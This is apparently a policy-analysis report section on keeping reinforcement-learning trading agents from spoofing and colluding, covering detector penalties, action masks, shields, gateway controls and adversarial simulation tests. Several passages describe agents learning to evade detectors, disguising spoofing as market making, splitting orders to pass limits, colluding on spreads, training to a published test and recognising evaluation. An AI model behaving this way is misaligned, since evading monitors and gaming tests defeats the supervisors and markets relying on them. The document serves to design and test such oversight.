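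The error rate is also likely to be higher outside Byrd's simulator, because its lawful traders did not include a professional market maker that constantly posts and cancels large orders. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned detector on such a trader in its own simulator. The detector raised false alarms in 15 of 100 sessions for a large market maker and in none of 400 sessions for other lawful traders. If one session in 1,000 contained a spoof, a detector with the market maker's 15% error rate would raise about 150 false alarms for every actual spoof. A firm that built this detector into the reward would teach an honest market-making agent to quote less.

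### Learning what the detector misses

A detector's error rate comes from a sample of ordinary sequences, but a learning agent tries many sequences and repeats the ones that earn reward. Suppose the detector misses one in every 10,000 variations of a spoof. A supervisor who tested 1,000 variations would probably find no misses. An agent that tried 50,000 during training would find about five. Because those variations earn the profit without the penalty, the agent would learn to use them.

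A larger λ does not help, because it makes only recognised spoofs less attractive, and training then favours spoofs that the detector misses. If λ is too small, the agent still gains from recognised spoofs after the penalty.

To measure how much an agent could gain this way, Nandi and colleagues ran an automated search for order schedules that profit by moving other traders' prices. The search multiplied the share of sessions with an alert by 100 points, ten times a typical gain, and subtracted the result from each schedule's score. A fixed schedule that the researchers wrote gained about 12 points a session and set off an alert in every test session. The schedule that the search found gained about 10 points a session and set off no alerts in 100 test sessions.

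Other results in the same paper are more encouraging. The alerts in that search came from fixed rules, but the learned detector flagged all 2,400 test sessions of the schedules that had evaded those rules. A search penalised for alerts from any of three detectors found no schedule that avoided them all. When the researchers used recorded price movements of Microsoft shares, avoiding the rules reduced the search's gain by about 70%. However, the learned detector had trained on schedules of the same general type, so its perfect record is little evidence that it would catch a spoofer that behaves differently.

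Using several detectors, as Byrd recommends, would also help catch other abuses. A detector that looks for posted and cancelled bids is not built to recognise the pump-and-dump that Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent learned, because that scheme used only completed trades. But each detector adds false alarms. In Nandi and colleagues' tests, combining three detectors raised false alarms on the large market maker from 15 to 23 in 100 sessions. The combination caught no additional searched schedules, because the learned detector had already caught them all.

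A firm can retrain the detector on whatever evasion the agent has discovered and then train the agent again, but the agent may then discover another. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a model that placed orders learned to spoof and to disguise its spoofing as legitimate market making. A duty to use detectors should therefore require the firm to check the finished agent with a different detector from the one that shaped its reward, because a low score on the original detector may only show that the agent learned to avoid it.

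### Why collusion is harder to penalise

Spoofing leaves a pattern in one agent's orders, whereas a colluding market maker sends only ordinary quotes. A penalty on wide spreads would also punish a firm that quotes widely because its costs are high.

Tran and Yu (2026) show in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that even the outcome for the whole market can be ambiguous. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning to set prices against a scripted rival. The agent learned to keep its price high when the rival copied its last price, and could learn to match the cuts when the rival repeatedly undercut it. Each type of agent then played against a copy of itself, and both pairs made nearly the full monopoly profit.

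To tell them apart, the researchers copied the running market, forced one agent to cut its price by 10% in the copy, and compared how the other reacted. If both charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, an agent that punishes cheating also drops to 1.63 in the next round. The agents trained against the undercutting rival did this, though the pair sustained high prices by punishment in only four of nine training runs. The other type did not react, so cheating would have been profitable.

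The difference does not appear in either agent's records, because neither cheats in normal play. To penalise punishment, the firm would have to repeatedly copy the market during training and force a price cut in the copy. It can do this in its own simulator but not with a real competitor's agent, whose responses it would have to guess.

A penalty on regret avoids the problem, because Hartline and colleagues' measure needs only one seller's own data and its costs. The penalty's weight, λ, must still be large enough to make collusion unprofitable. In the market-making example, collusion brings each firm an extra $1,000 a day and a regret of $500, so it remains more profitable unless λ is above two. The firm would also need the full test, because Hartline and colleagues showed in 2025 that an opponent can manipulate an algorithm that passes only the simpler test into charging more than the competitive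 price.

A duty could instead limit the weight an agent gives to future profit, since an agent that counts only current profit ignores the threat of later retaliation. When Tran and Yu set the discount factor to zero, an agent trained against the undercutting rival ended up close to the competitive price. A supervisor could check this setting in the code. But a market maker needs some foresight to manage its stock. The restriction also would not stop agents from trading too cautiously because of errors in learning. In Tran and Yu's simulated trading market, Q-learning agents with no foresight traded even more cautiously than those that planned ahead.

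## Restricting the orders an agent can send

A firm can use a penalty to make an order less profitable, or it can make the order impossible to send. An action mask removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices in a given situation. A shield sits between the agent and the market, tracks the sequence of actions, and blocks any that would break a formal rule. Pre-trade controls act at the gateway, the firm's last system before the exchange. These are hard constraints, because the agent can't get past them however much profit it would gain.

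### Action masks

A policy usually gives each action a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(a) = exp[z(a)] ÷ Σⱼ exp[z(j)]

The agent in the earlier example scores reposting a large bid at 4, selling at 2 and waiting at 1, and it reposts 84% of the time. A mask replaces the score of a forbidden action with a huge negative number. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives −100,000,000 as an example. Masking the repost action reduces its probability to zero, compared with 13% under Byrd's reranking, and raises selling to 73% and waiting to 27%.

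Masks suit rules that depend only on the current situation, such as position limits. The market maker in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) normally has six actions, but at its inventory limit it has only the three on the side that reduces its holdings. A mask cannot remove "post a false bid", because whether a bid is false depends on what the agent would do next.

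### Masking in training, in live trading, or in both

Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game, using a mask that blocked them from selecting units they could not command. The agents scored 40 points on every map size. When the researchers removed the mask after training, the score fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, where the agent tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

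Training never directly adjusts the score of a masked action, so a trading agent trained under a mask would learn nothing about the drawbacks of false bids. The firm must therefore keep the mask on in the live market.

Adding the mask only in live trading causes a different problem. The agent in the first spoofing example would have learned to buy 400 shares at $10.02 because it could then profit by spoofing. If the mask then blocks the large bid, the agent still buys, has to sell at $10.00, and loses $8 each time. It may also post bids just under the size the mask forbids.

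A firm that masks in both phases can still get wrong value estimates if its learning calculation includes forbidden actions. In Q-learning, the value of buying includes the value of the best action in the situation that follows. Suppose the only permitted action after buying is to sell at an $8 loss. The mask has kept the agent from ever trying a false bid, so its estimate for that action is still the initial zero. If the software takes the highest value among all actions, it uses that zero and treats the purchase as harmless. The value of buying reflects the $8 loss only if the software takes the highest value among permitted actions.

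*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) reports that trading simulators use masks inconsistently, often applying them when the agent acts but not in this calculation. A rule that requires a mask should therefore require it in both places.

Huang and Ontañón also compared masks with penalties. On the largest map, where only about one unit choice in 300 was valid, agents that lost points for invalid actions scored 0.5 at most because they hardly ever found a valid action to learn from. An agent with six trading actions would find valid ones much more easily, so the result is little evidence of whether penalties would slow its learning.

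### A shield for one spoofing rule

A shield can enforce rules about sequences of actions because it keeps track of earlier ones. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces the idea to software that monitors other programs as they run. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted it to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

One of their examples is a controller for a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once the controller opens the inlet valve, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to two litres enter each second. Opening the valve at 97 litres could therefore make the tank overflow, so the shield stops the controller from opening it above 93 litres.

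To build a shield, an engineer writes the rule as a state machine, which is a list of states and the events that lead from one to another, and writes a rough model of what the environment can do. A program then finds every state from which the environment could force a breach, and the shield blocks any action that could lead to one of those states.

A rule against spoofing on the buy side could read: *the agent must not sell shares while its own bids total more than 1,000 shares, or for two seconds afterwards.* The numbers are only illustrative, and a full version would need a mirror rule for large offers. The state machine has four permitted states:

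| State | Situation | What the shield blocks | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | No offers in the book; bids of 1,000 shares or fewer | Nothing | Posting an offer leads to Offering; bids above 1,000 lead to Large bid |
| Offering | An offer in the book; bids of 1,000 shares or fewer | Raising bids above 1,000 | When no offers remain, back to Clear |
| Large bid | Bids above 1,000 shares | All sell orders | When bids drop to 1,000 or fewer, to Cooling |
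| Cooling | Bids dropped to 1,000 or fewer less than two seconds ago | All sell orders | After two seconds, to Clear; new bids above 1,000 lead to Large bid |

In the Offering state, the shield has to account for possible later trades. Posting a large bid next to an offer does not itself break the rule, but another trader could fill the offer at any moment and cause a forbidden sale.

The table below runs the first spoofing example through the shield, followed by a lawful market maker that holds 800 shares.

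| Event | Shield | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofer buys 400 shares at $10.02 | Allows | Clear |
| Spoofer bids for 5,000 shares at $9.99 | Allows | Large bid |
| Price climbs; spoofer tries to sell 400 shares at $10.06 | Blocks | Large bid |
| Spoofer cancels its bids | Allows | Cooling |
| Spoofer sells two seconds later | Allows | Clear |
| | | |
| Market maker offers 400 shares at $10.02 | Allows | Offering |
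| Market maker bids for 800 shares at $10.00 | Allows | Offering |
| Somebody buys the 400 shares | | Clear |
| Market maker raises its bids to 2,000 shares | Allows | Large bid |
| News arrives; market maker cancels its bids | Allows | Cooling |
| Market maker offers its other 400 shares two seconds later | Allows | Offering |

If the best bid falls back to $10.00 within the two seconds, the spoofer loses $8 instead of making $16. An agent trained with the shield would have no reason to keep posting false bids for this purpose. But the shield doesn't block the false bids themselves, which American law prohibits whether or not a sale follows.

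The rule also can't distinguish between the two traders in the earlier example, who each offered 400 shares and then bid for 2,000, so the shield blocks the large bid in both cases.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. This works like a mask, except that the list can also depend on what happened earlier. Alternatively, a shield can check the agent's choice and replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this second kind of shield must stay on after training, because the agent may still choose forbidden actions even if training penalised them. If training instead gives a forbidden action the reward earned by its replacement, the agent never learns to avoid it.

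In experiments that included driving a simulated car and playing an Atari game, shielded agents never broke the rules and performed at least as well as unshielded ones. Shielding would probably reduce performance more in trading, because a spoof is often the most profitable thing an agent can do, whereas a crash lowered the simulated car's score.

### What a shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent cannot break the rule, whatever it has learned, as long as the environment behaves as the model assumes. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a breach. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee that covers every change the model allows, including the worst one an adversary could pick. It also requires that the shield always leave the agent at least one action. The spoofing shield meets this requirement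 because the agent may always cancel or wait.

For a supervisor, the main attraction is that she can check four states by hand without understanding the neural network behind them. But the guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- **The model is right about the exchange.** If the engineer assumed that every cancellation succeeds and the exchange rejects one, the shield may return to Clear with 5,000 shares of bids still in the book. The next sale would break the rule. Waiting for the exchange's confirmation would fix this particular error.
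- **The shield sees every relevant order.** It cannot count bids that the agent posts through another system.
- **The rule describes the misconduct.** The proof concerns sales and bids above 1,000 shares, not intent or deception.

Some shields allow a small risk of a breach. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in a game where the agent may slip into lava. If an agent took 100 independent risks of 1% each, it would have a 63% chance of at least one breach. A regulator that accepted such a threshold would therefore also have to limit how often the agent could take the risk.

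Recent trading work mostly applies these methods to simpler limits. *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025) describes a learning agent with a shield and hard constraints on its share of market volume, its prices and trading with itself. Of these constraints, only the ban on self-trading directly targets a form of manipulation.

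*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes writing a firm's limits in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and rejecting any order that the software cannot prove to be within them. The paper claims that this would prove to regulators that erroneous orders cannot reach the market. But with a value limit of $60,000, the software would accept the false bid for 5,000 shares at $9.99, because it could prove that the order's value of $49,950 is within the limit.

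### Controls at the gateway

Gateway controls apply to any agent, however the firm trained it. European firms must already have several of them, and the table also includes measures that go beyond existing rules.

| Control | What it rejects | Main purpose | Effect on manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders far from the market price | Errors | Almost none, since false bids sit near the market price |
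| Order size limit | Single orders above a set size | Errors | Stops one large false bid but not the same amount in pieces |
| Position limit | Orders that could take holdings past a limit | Excessive risk | Limits how much a pump-and-dump can buy |
| Message limit | New orders after too many messages or cancellations | Runaway software | Slows an agent that reposts false bids constantly |
| Minimum resting time | Cancellations that come too soon | Fleeting orders | Makes it more likely that somebody fills a false bid |
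| Cap on total resting orders | Orders that take one side's total past a limit | Large totals built from small orders | Catches a split false bid within one account |
| Self-match block | Orders that would trade with the agent's own | Self-trading | Prevents sham trades within one account |

FMSB describes price collars and limits on order size, positions and losses as controls on how much risk a model can take. In its example of learning agents that make markets in corporate bonds, it accepts that an agent could discover spoofing and calls for separate controls to detect such patterns. So the industry's own review does not rely on the collars and limits to prevent manipulation.

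Message limits are poorly suited to stopping spoofing. Nandi and colleagues tested one that blocks new orders from an account once it has sent at least 20 orders in half an hour and its cancellations exceed 90% of its orders. If the first spoofer reposted its bids six times, it would send nine orders and seven cancellations, a ratio of 78%. It could send twice as many of each without being blocked.

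A minimum resting time deters spoofing only if false bids are likely enough to fill. Spoofing earned the agent $24 more than selling honestly. If a complete fill of its 5,000-share bid would cost it five cents a share, or $250, the chance of a fill would have to exceed 9.6% to deter the spoof. In Cartea and colleagues' Cisco data, bids at the best price in a buy-heavy book filled only 7.1% of the time within five seconds, and a bid behind the best price would presumably fill less often. The rule would also cost an honest market maker $50 if it prevented the firm from withdrawing a 500-share bid before the price fell by ten cents.

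The rule would at least be easy to build into some agents. The market maker in *Resolving Latency and Inventory Risk in Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses how long its quotes stay in the book as part of each action, so a mask could remove the shortest times from its options.

The self-match block had the clearest success in Nandi and colleagues' tests, which gave two language models lawful trading tasks. The only alerts came from orders that traded with the model's own quotes. One model sent such orders in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without controls and in none with them. Written instructions are less dependable. In *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language-model traders still submitted orders that broke the simulated market's rules.

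A strict cap can also make a detector look better than it is. If the cap limits an agent's resting orders to twice the normal depth of the book, a detector that raises alerts only at three times the normal depth will never raise one. Nandi and colleagues prove this for their own cap and detector. A supervisor who saw a year without alerts would know that the cap worked but couldn't tell whether the detector did.

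### What the restrictions cost

Banning cancellations would remove spoofing almost completely, because a false bid would stay in the book until somebody filled it or the day ended. Byrd's agent without resting orders or cancellations did not spoof. But the ban would also end market making as firms practise it. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, every action cancels old quotes and places new orders. A market maker that couldn't do this would have to quote much wider spreads to cover the losses it made whenever prices moved.

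The ban would also hurt investors. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has posted offers to sell five units. It cancels two of the offers and sells those units immediately. Under the ban, it would have to wait for buyers.

A limit on opposite-side size, like the spoofing shield above, is less burdensome because the agent can still cancel at any time. Under a 1,000-share limit, for example, a market maker could bid for no more than 1,000 shares while it also had shares on offer. But the limit is hard to set. A 1,000-share limit would allow the 125-share bid that could tilt Microsoft's order book. A 100-share limit would block that bid, but it would also keep market makers from quoting ordinary amounts on both sides, because the average quantity at Microsoft's best bid is more than 100 shares.

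Nandi and colleagues measured the effects of a simpler cap, which limits an agent's total on each side of the book whether or not it is trading on the other side. A cap of twice the normal depth barely affected programs that carried out an investor's order. One patient market maker lost 31% of its volume but had no detectable loss of profit. Under a cap equal to the normal depth, the two larger market makers almost stopped trading, and one investor's program filled 20 percentage points less of its order. The message limit, which did little to identify spoofing, reduced the most active market maker's volume by 9%.

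It is unclear how much protection these caps provide. In a separate simulator with more than 1,100 artificial traders, orders equal to the normal depth had moved the price about as much after one second as orders six times as large. If real markets behave the same way, a cap of twice the normal depth would leave most of a false bid's effect intact. However, part of the movement may have come from other traders filling the orders rather than from traders being misled by the order book.

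### Abuse that stays within every limit

An agent can often divide a forbidden order into permitted ones. Nandi and colleagues' per-order check would reject one order for 60 units but accept six orders for 10 units each at the same price. In their test, a scripted trader made as much money with this check as without it. A cap on the total size of its orders turned its gain into a loss, but prices in that test moved only when the order book was sufficiently unbalanced, which made the cap look unusually effective. When they assumed that prices respond gradually, automated searches still found order schedules that gained from false orders under the same cap.

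False bids are harder to stop when an agent spreads its orders over several accounts. If five accounts each bid for 1,000 shares while a sixth sells 400, a separate shield on each account would block nothing. Separate shields would also fail if the agent posts false bids on one exchange and sells on another, or sells a linked futures contract. The firm could run one shield over all its accounts and venues, but that shield would have to collect every order and fill before approving the next sale, which would slow the agent down. The shield would also have no data on what the same client does through another broker.

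Other schemes contain no forbidden step. A pump-and-dump, for example, needs no large resting bid. Another rule could stop an agent from selling soon after heavy buying, but it would also stop an honest investor from selling when bad news arrives just after a purchase.

Collusion is even harder to prevent with these controls. Two market makers can keep their spreads at four cents with quotes that pass every control in the table and never trigger the spoofing shield. A maximum spread of two cents would end the overcharge, but the regulator would then be setting prices. If the cost of handling a pair of trades rose from one cent to three, both firms would have to trade at a loss under that cap or stop quoting.

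Giving an agent fewer possible actions might even make collusion more durable, as simpler strategies did for the pricing agents that Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn studied. A firm that restricts a market maker to a few possible spreads would therefore have reason to test whether the restriction makes collusion easier.

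## Testing an agent adversarially in a simulated market

Masks, shields and gateway controls do not stop an agent from running a pump-and-dump through ordinary trades, or two market makers from keeping their spreads wide. A firm can test a finished agent for such behavior by putting it in a simulated market, giving it a chance to profit from misconduct, and recording what happens. This is an adversarial test, whereas an ordinary test measures how well the agent trades under normal conditions.

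### Choosing a simulator

In an agent-based simulator, each artificial trader is a small program with its own rule for sending orders. *Agent-based Liquidity Risk Modelling for Financial Markets* (2025) lists ABIDES and MAXE among the popular simulators. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) notes that engineers can set up ABIDES so that the other traders respond to the orders of the agent being tested. The main advantage for an adversarial test is that the engineer decides which traders can be deceived. She can add ten traders that read the order book, or stop the traders from reading it and see whether the agent's profit disappears. The drawback is that she has to invent the traders' rules.

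A statistical simulator has no individual traders. It draws new orders, cancellations and trades at the rates at which they followed each state of the real order book. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, describe that state by the spread and by the imbalance at the best prices:

imbalance = (shares at best bid − shares at best offer) ÷ (shares at best bid + shares at best offer)

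They estimated the rates from two years of data on four American shares that trade at around $30.

A simulator of this kind could wrongly clear the spoofer from the first example. After the spoofer bought its 400 shares, 500 shares remained at the best bid and 600 at the best offer, an imbalance of −0.09. The spoofer posted its false bids one cent below the best bid, where they do not count towards the imbalance, so the simulated market would not react to them and the spoof would earn nothing. A false bid for 5,000 shares at the best price would have raised the imbalance to 0.80 and changed the simulated orders.

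A learned order-book model is a neural network that predicts the next message to the exchange from the messages before it. The engineer inserts the agent's orders among the predicted messages, and later predictions can respond to them. The network may learn reactions that nobody thought to program, but the engineer can't make it react more readily to misleading orders or find out which traders are reacting. It can also be slow. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models, which needed between 39 seconds and 12 minutes on a specialised chip to generate about 40,000 messages. At those speeds, 30,000 runs would take one chip between two weeks and eight months.

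An agent-based simulator is therefore the best choice for a spoofing test, because the firm can control the deception directly.

### Calibration and opponents

Calibration means adjusting the simulator until its output resembles the real market. Noble and colleagues compared 1,000 simulated trading hours with real data for Pfizer shares. The simulator closely matched the real mix of orders, cancellations and trades, the average volatility and most five-minute price changes, but it produced too few large price moves. The estimated probabilities of each event hardly changed between six-month periods, but the pace of trading changed, so a firm would have to update its simulator from time to time.

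A spoofing test also needs simulated traders that react realistically to the order book. An engineer could vary the number of traders who read the book until the simulated fill rates match those that Cartea and colleagues estimated for balanced and buy-heavy books. A match would still be imperfect evidence that the traders react realistically to spoofing, because spoofers presumably did not cause most of the imbalances in the real books.

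Before Byrd trained any agent, he checked that spoofing could be profitable in his simulator. He ran his programmed spoofer for 1,160 simulated days, 20 for each spoofing configuration and 200 for an honest version. An adversarial test needs the same check, because if a programmed spoofer can't make money in the simulated market, an agent that doesn't spoof there might still spoof where it is profitable.

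Byrd also gave the spoofer a large speed advantage. Its messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the fast traders' messages took between 21 and 399 microseconds, at least 600 times as long. This advantage suits an adversarial test, which should include at least one market where the abuse is easy, though it would be a flaw in a forecast of how much spoofing will occur.

To test for collusion, the firm also needs rival learning agents. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that collusion broke down when pricing agents were matched with agents from other training runs. An agent tested only against separately trained rivals could therefore appear competitive but still collude with a copy of itself deployed by another client of the same vendor. The rivals should include both copies of the agent and agents trained separately.

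### A complete test plan

Suppose a duty requires a firm to show that its market-making agent commits spoofing or benchmark manipulation on no more than 1% of days. The plan below would test this for one company's shares. The numbers are illustrative, except for the first 1,010 traders, which come from Byrd.

| Step | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Freeze the agent | Stores a copy of the trained policy and tests only that copy |
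| Calibrate | Fits the simulator to 60 days of order data, with fill rates within two percentage points of the real ones in balanced and tilted books |
| Populate | Adds 500 random traders, 500 value traders, 10 traders that read the order book, and two rival market-making agents |
| Check that abuse pays | Runs a scripted spoofer and a scripted benchmark manipulator for 20 days each, and adjusts the market if either fails to profit |
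| Set the probes | Prepares four scenarios: the ordinary market; 100 order-book readers instead of 10; a thin order book; and a contract that pays the agent the day's average price on 10,000 shares |
| Measure | Each day, takes the five cancelled orders that a detector scores highest and reruns each one 100 times visible and 100 times hidden; in the contract scenario, also looks for trades that lose money and pay only through the contract |
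| Set the pass mark | Requires no violation in 300 days of each scenario |
| Run | Simulates 1,200 days |
| Report | Gives every result, including earlier failed attempts, with the random numbers needed to repeat each day |

The hidden reruns adapt a control used by Nigmatulin and colleagues, who inserted the same orders twice from the same starting point. In one run the model received the orders as input, and in the other the orders filled but the model had no record of them. Any difference in price between the runs came from the model's reaction. In the spoofing test, the order-book readers would ignore the agent's order in the hidden runs, although anyone could still fill it. The order would count as a violation if it made money when visible and lost money when hidden. This applies the earlier counterfactual test of intent to one order at a time.

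The number of reruns depends on how noisy the results are. To distinguish an effect of size P from zero by three standard errors, where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of one result, the firm needs

n = 9σ² ÷ P²

In the first example, the false bid was worth $24 to the spoofer. If the difference between a visible run and its paired hidden run has a standard deviation of $80, the firm needs 9 × 80² ÷ 24², or 100 pairs. For a false bid worth $6, it would need 1,600 pairs.

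### How many clean days are enough

Suppose the agent commits a violation on a share p of days, independently from one day to the next. The chance that n days are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean days | Violation rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
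|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

An agent that spoofs on one day in 1,000 would pass a 300-day test 74% of the time. Even at a true violation rate of 1%, a firm that ran an agent in 20 shares for 250 trading days, or 5,000 share-days, could expect 50 violations.

The four scenarios don't need extra days to keep the error at 5%, because an agent that spoofs on 1% of days in just one of them has a 5% chance of passing that one and must pass all four. But if the firm could retake the test, trying ten times with new random numbers and reporting only the best attempt, the same agent would pass about 40% of the time. A rule therefore has to account for the number of attempts, which is hard to verify when the firm runs the simulator on its own computers.

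A pass mark of zero can also fail honest agents if the measure records false violations. With one false alarm per 1,000 days, an honest agent would fail the 1,200-day test 70% of the time. The rule could instead allow one violation per scenario and require about 474 days, which gives the same 1% bound. Missed violations make the test too lenient. If the measure catches only four violations in five, 300 clean days rule out only rates above 1.25%.

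All of this assumes independent days, and 300 runs started from the same recorded morning are not independent. Nigmatulin and colleagues treat trading days, not runs, as the independent unit. When they estimated the size of price reactions from fewer than five days, the error margins often looked narrower than those from the full sample but contained the full-sample value only 40% to 68% of the time.

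A firm that has to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 can avoid simulating most of the 30,000 days by starting each run in a situation where the agent is most likely to break the rules. Suppose the agent gains by spoofing only when it holds a lot of stock in a thin market, which happens on one day in 100. If 300 runs from that position are all clean, the rate there is below 1%, and the rate over all days is below 1 in 10,000. This holds only if the estimate of one day in 100 is right and no other situation would lead the agent to spoof. The firm has to search for such situations, and finding none doesn't establish how often the agent would spoof.

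### Whether simulated traders react like real ones

A simulator can match the usual statistics of prices and orders and still react wrongly to the agent's trades. Before Noble and colleagues added a correction, their model reproduced the mix of events and average volatility. But when they simulated a large purchase split into small orders, the price rose in proportion to the amount bought and then stayed at its peak. In real markets, the rise slows as the purchase continues, and part of it reverses afterwards.

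This error could hide a pump-and-dump. The agent in Tsaknaki and colleagues' experiment profited because twenty small purchases raised the price more than one large sale lowered it. If every share in the simulation moves the price by the same amount, the sale cancels the rise and the scheme earns nothing. An agent that trades this way would then break even or lose money in the test, and a measure based on profit would not flag it.

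Noble and colleagues corrected the error by making sales more likely after heavy buying, and purchases more likely after heavy selling. They set the strength of this effect to fit a theoretical curve, because fitting it to real large orders requires records that firms keep private. Before the correction, a simulated strategy seemed to earn more the larger the position it could hold. Once its own trades moved the price, its profits stopped rising or fell beyond a certain position size.

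The best recent evidence on learned models comes from Nigmatulin and colleagues, who used January 2026 data for five Nasdaq shares. They compared the models' reactions with a well-documented regularity:

price change = σ × Y × (Q ÷ V)^β

Here σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the size of the whole order, V is the day's volume, and Y and β are constants of about 0.5 in real markets. With β at 0.5, an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. In the models, β ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, so quadrupling the order would move the price 2.4 to 5.4 times as far. For AMD shares, the models' Y was also 4 to 17 times its real value.

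Real prices fall back to about two thirds of their peak soon after a large order ends. None of the models showed a credible fall on any of the five shares, and four of the five simulated prices for AMD kept moving in the direction of the order. The researchers suspect that the models' short memories caused this. They conclude that such models are not yet suitable for training agents that execute large orders.

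Manipulating a benchmark would be far too easy in these simulated markets, because a small purchase would move the average price much further than on Nasdaq. An agent might therefore fail a test in one of them even if it could not profit from the same manipulation in real trading.

Scores for statistical likeness to real data, such as those from *LOB-Bench* (2025), did not show which models reacted most realistically. Models with higher scores tended to react more realistically for Google shares but less realistically for Microsoft shares. A rule that required only a high score could therefore lead firms to choose a worse simulator.

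The researchers inserted only orders that traded immediately, so these results don't show how a learned model responds to a large bid that the agent later cancels, and a spoofing test depends on that response.

Evidence that results carry over to live trading is weaker still. Both teams compared simulated markets with recorded data or theory. Neither compared an agent's conduct in a simulator with its conduct on an exchange. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (2026) claims that its simulations can validate a strategy before and after deployment because they reproduce behaviour seen in live trading. Given the results on likeness, this doesn't justify the claim. The paper's finding that the response to a strategy changes markedly between market phases is more useful, because it means a firm has to test in more than one phase. Until somebody compares simulated and live conduct directly, a supervisor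 can't convert a rate of 1% in the simulator into a rate on an exchange.

### Regret audits for collusion

The firm can test for collusion by measuring the agent's regret, the profit it missed by not changing its quotes, because collusion leaves no violations to count. For each period, the firm needs to know the spread the agent quoted, the volume it traded, its costs, and the volume it would have traded at every other spread.

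A simulator can supply the last item. The engineer repeats each period with a different spread for the agent, lets the customers respond, and replays the rival's original quotes, since regret excludes retaliation. The two market makers that each quoted four cents would produce these results:

| Spread the agent quotes | Pairs it handles | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 100,000 | $1,000 |
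| 3 cents | 100,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 cents (its actual quote) | 50,000 | $1,500 |
| 5 cents | 0 | $0 |

The agent's regret is $500 a day. If the daily difference between quoting three cents and four has a standard deviation of $2,000, detecting that regret takes 144 days by the formula for reruns. Detecting a regret of $100 would take 3,600 days, so the number of days the audit needs depends heavily on the pass mark.

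Live records don't show how much would have traded at spreads the firm never quoted, so an honest firm may have to quote unprofitable spreads to clear itself in an audit that uses Hartline and colleagues' pessimistic regret. In the simulator, trying those spreads takes only computing time. The engineer also knows every artificial trader's private valuation, so she can calculate what the market maker loses to better-informed traders, which is the hardest of its costs to estimate in a live market.

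One weakness of the simulated audit is that its result depends on how the artificial customers behave. If the engineer makes them too loyal, few will switch to a market maker that quotes three cents, and a collusive agent will show little regret. A supervisor would need to check the customers' behaviour against real data, much as she would check fill rates for a spoofing test.

### Training to the test

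If a regulator publishes the whole test, a firm can train on it. Suppose the published scenarios always contain ten traders that respond to a large bid within 400 microseconds. The firm could add such markets to training with a heavy penalty for spoofing and leave the rest unchanged. The agent might then learn to spoof only when responses arrive later than that.

This can also happen without bad faith. If a firm trains 100 agents, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and runs each through the 300-day test, about five will pass by luck. If the firm deploys one of them, it may sincerely believe the agent is safe. An agent built on a language model might also recognise that it is being tested.

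A regulator would do better to publish the definition of a violation, the pass mark and some practice scenarios, and to keep secret the opponents' rules and the starting positions used in the real test. If the whole test were secret, engineers would have no standard to build to. Each failed firm would need some explanation, which would gradually reveal the secret parts. The tester could limit the leak by giving the firm one recorded violation rather than the full set of scenarios.

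### Simulation as a compliance standard

Raschner's idea of mandatory simulations would make adversarial testing a condition of trading, though deciding who runs the simulator would be the hardest part.

A firm can test its own agent cheaply and knows which situations are likely to make it misbehave. But the firm chooses the agent's opponents, and an outsider would struggle to find out how many failed attempts it left out of the report. An exchange has order records that identify each trading firm, which would help it calibrate the simulation, but as Azzutti and colleagues pointed out, it depends for its income on the firms it would examine. A supervisor or an independent laboratory has less reason to be lenient but would have to hire engineers and buy data.

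The most workable arrangement would probably split the work between the firm and an independent laboratory. The firm would use the practice scenarios during development and then give the laboratory a frozen copy of the agent. The laboratory, paid through a levy on all firms, would run the secret test once. Byrd simulated 1,160 days for his preliminary check alone, so the plan's 1,200 days are a realistic amount of computing. The 30,000 days needed for a rate of 1 in 10,000 would be much harder to justify for every new version of every agent.

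The laboratory would also have to give the agent all its usual inputs. Many agents use news, prices from other exchanges or the firm's own forecasts, so a simulator that produces only an order book can't run them as the firm would deploy them. The laboratory could supply artificial news and linked prices, but it would have to calibrate each one separately.

The laboratory would have to change the market data and the secret opponents over time. It could update the data every six months, since Noble and colleagues' event probabilities were stable over periods of that length. It should change the opponents more often, ideally for each group of agents it tests. New opponents could make the test easier or harder, which would be unfair to firms tested at different times. To prevent this, the laboratory could run the same scripted spoofer and the same honest agent through every version of the test,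 and adjust the opponents until both score about as they did before.

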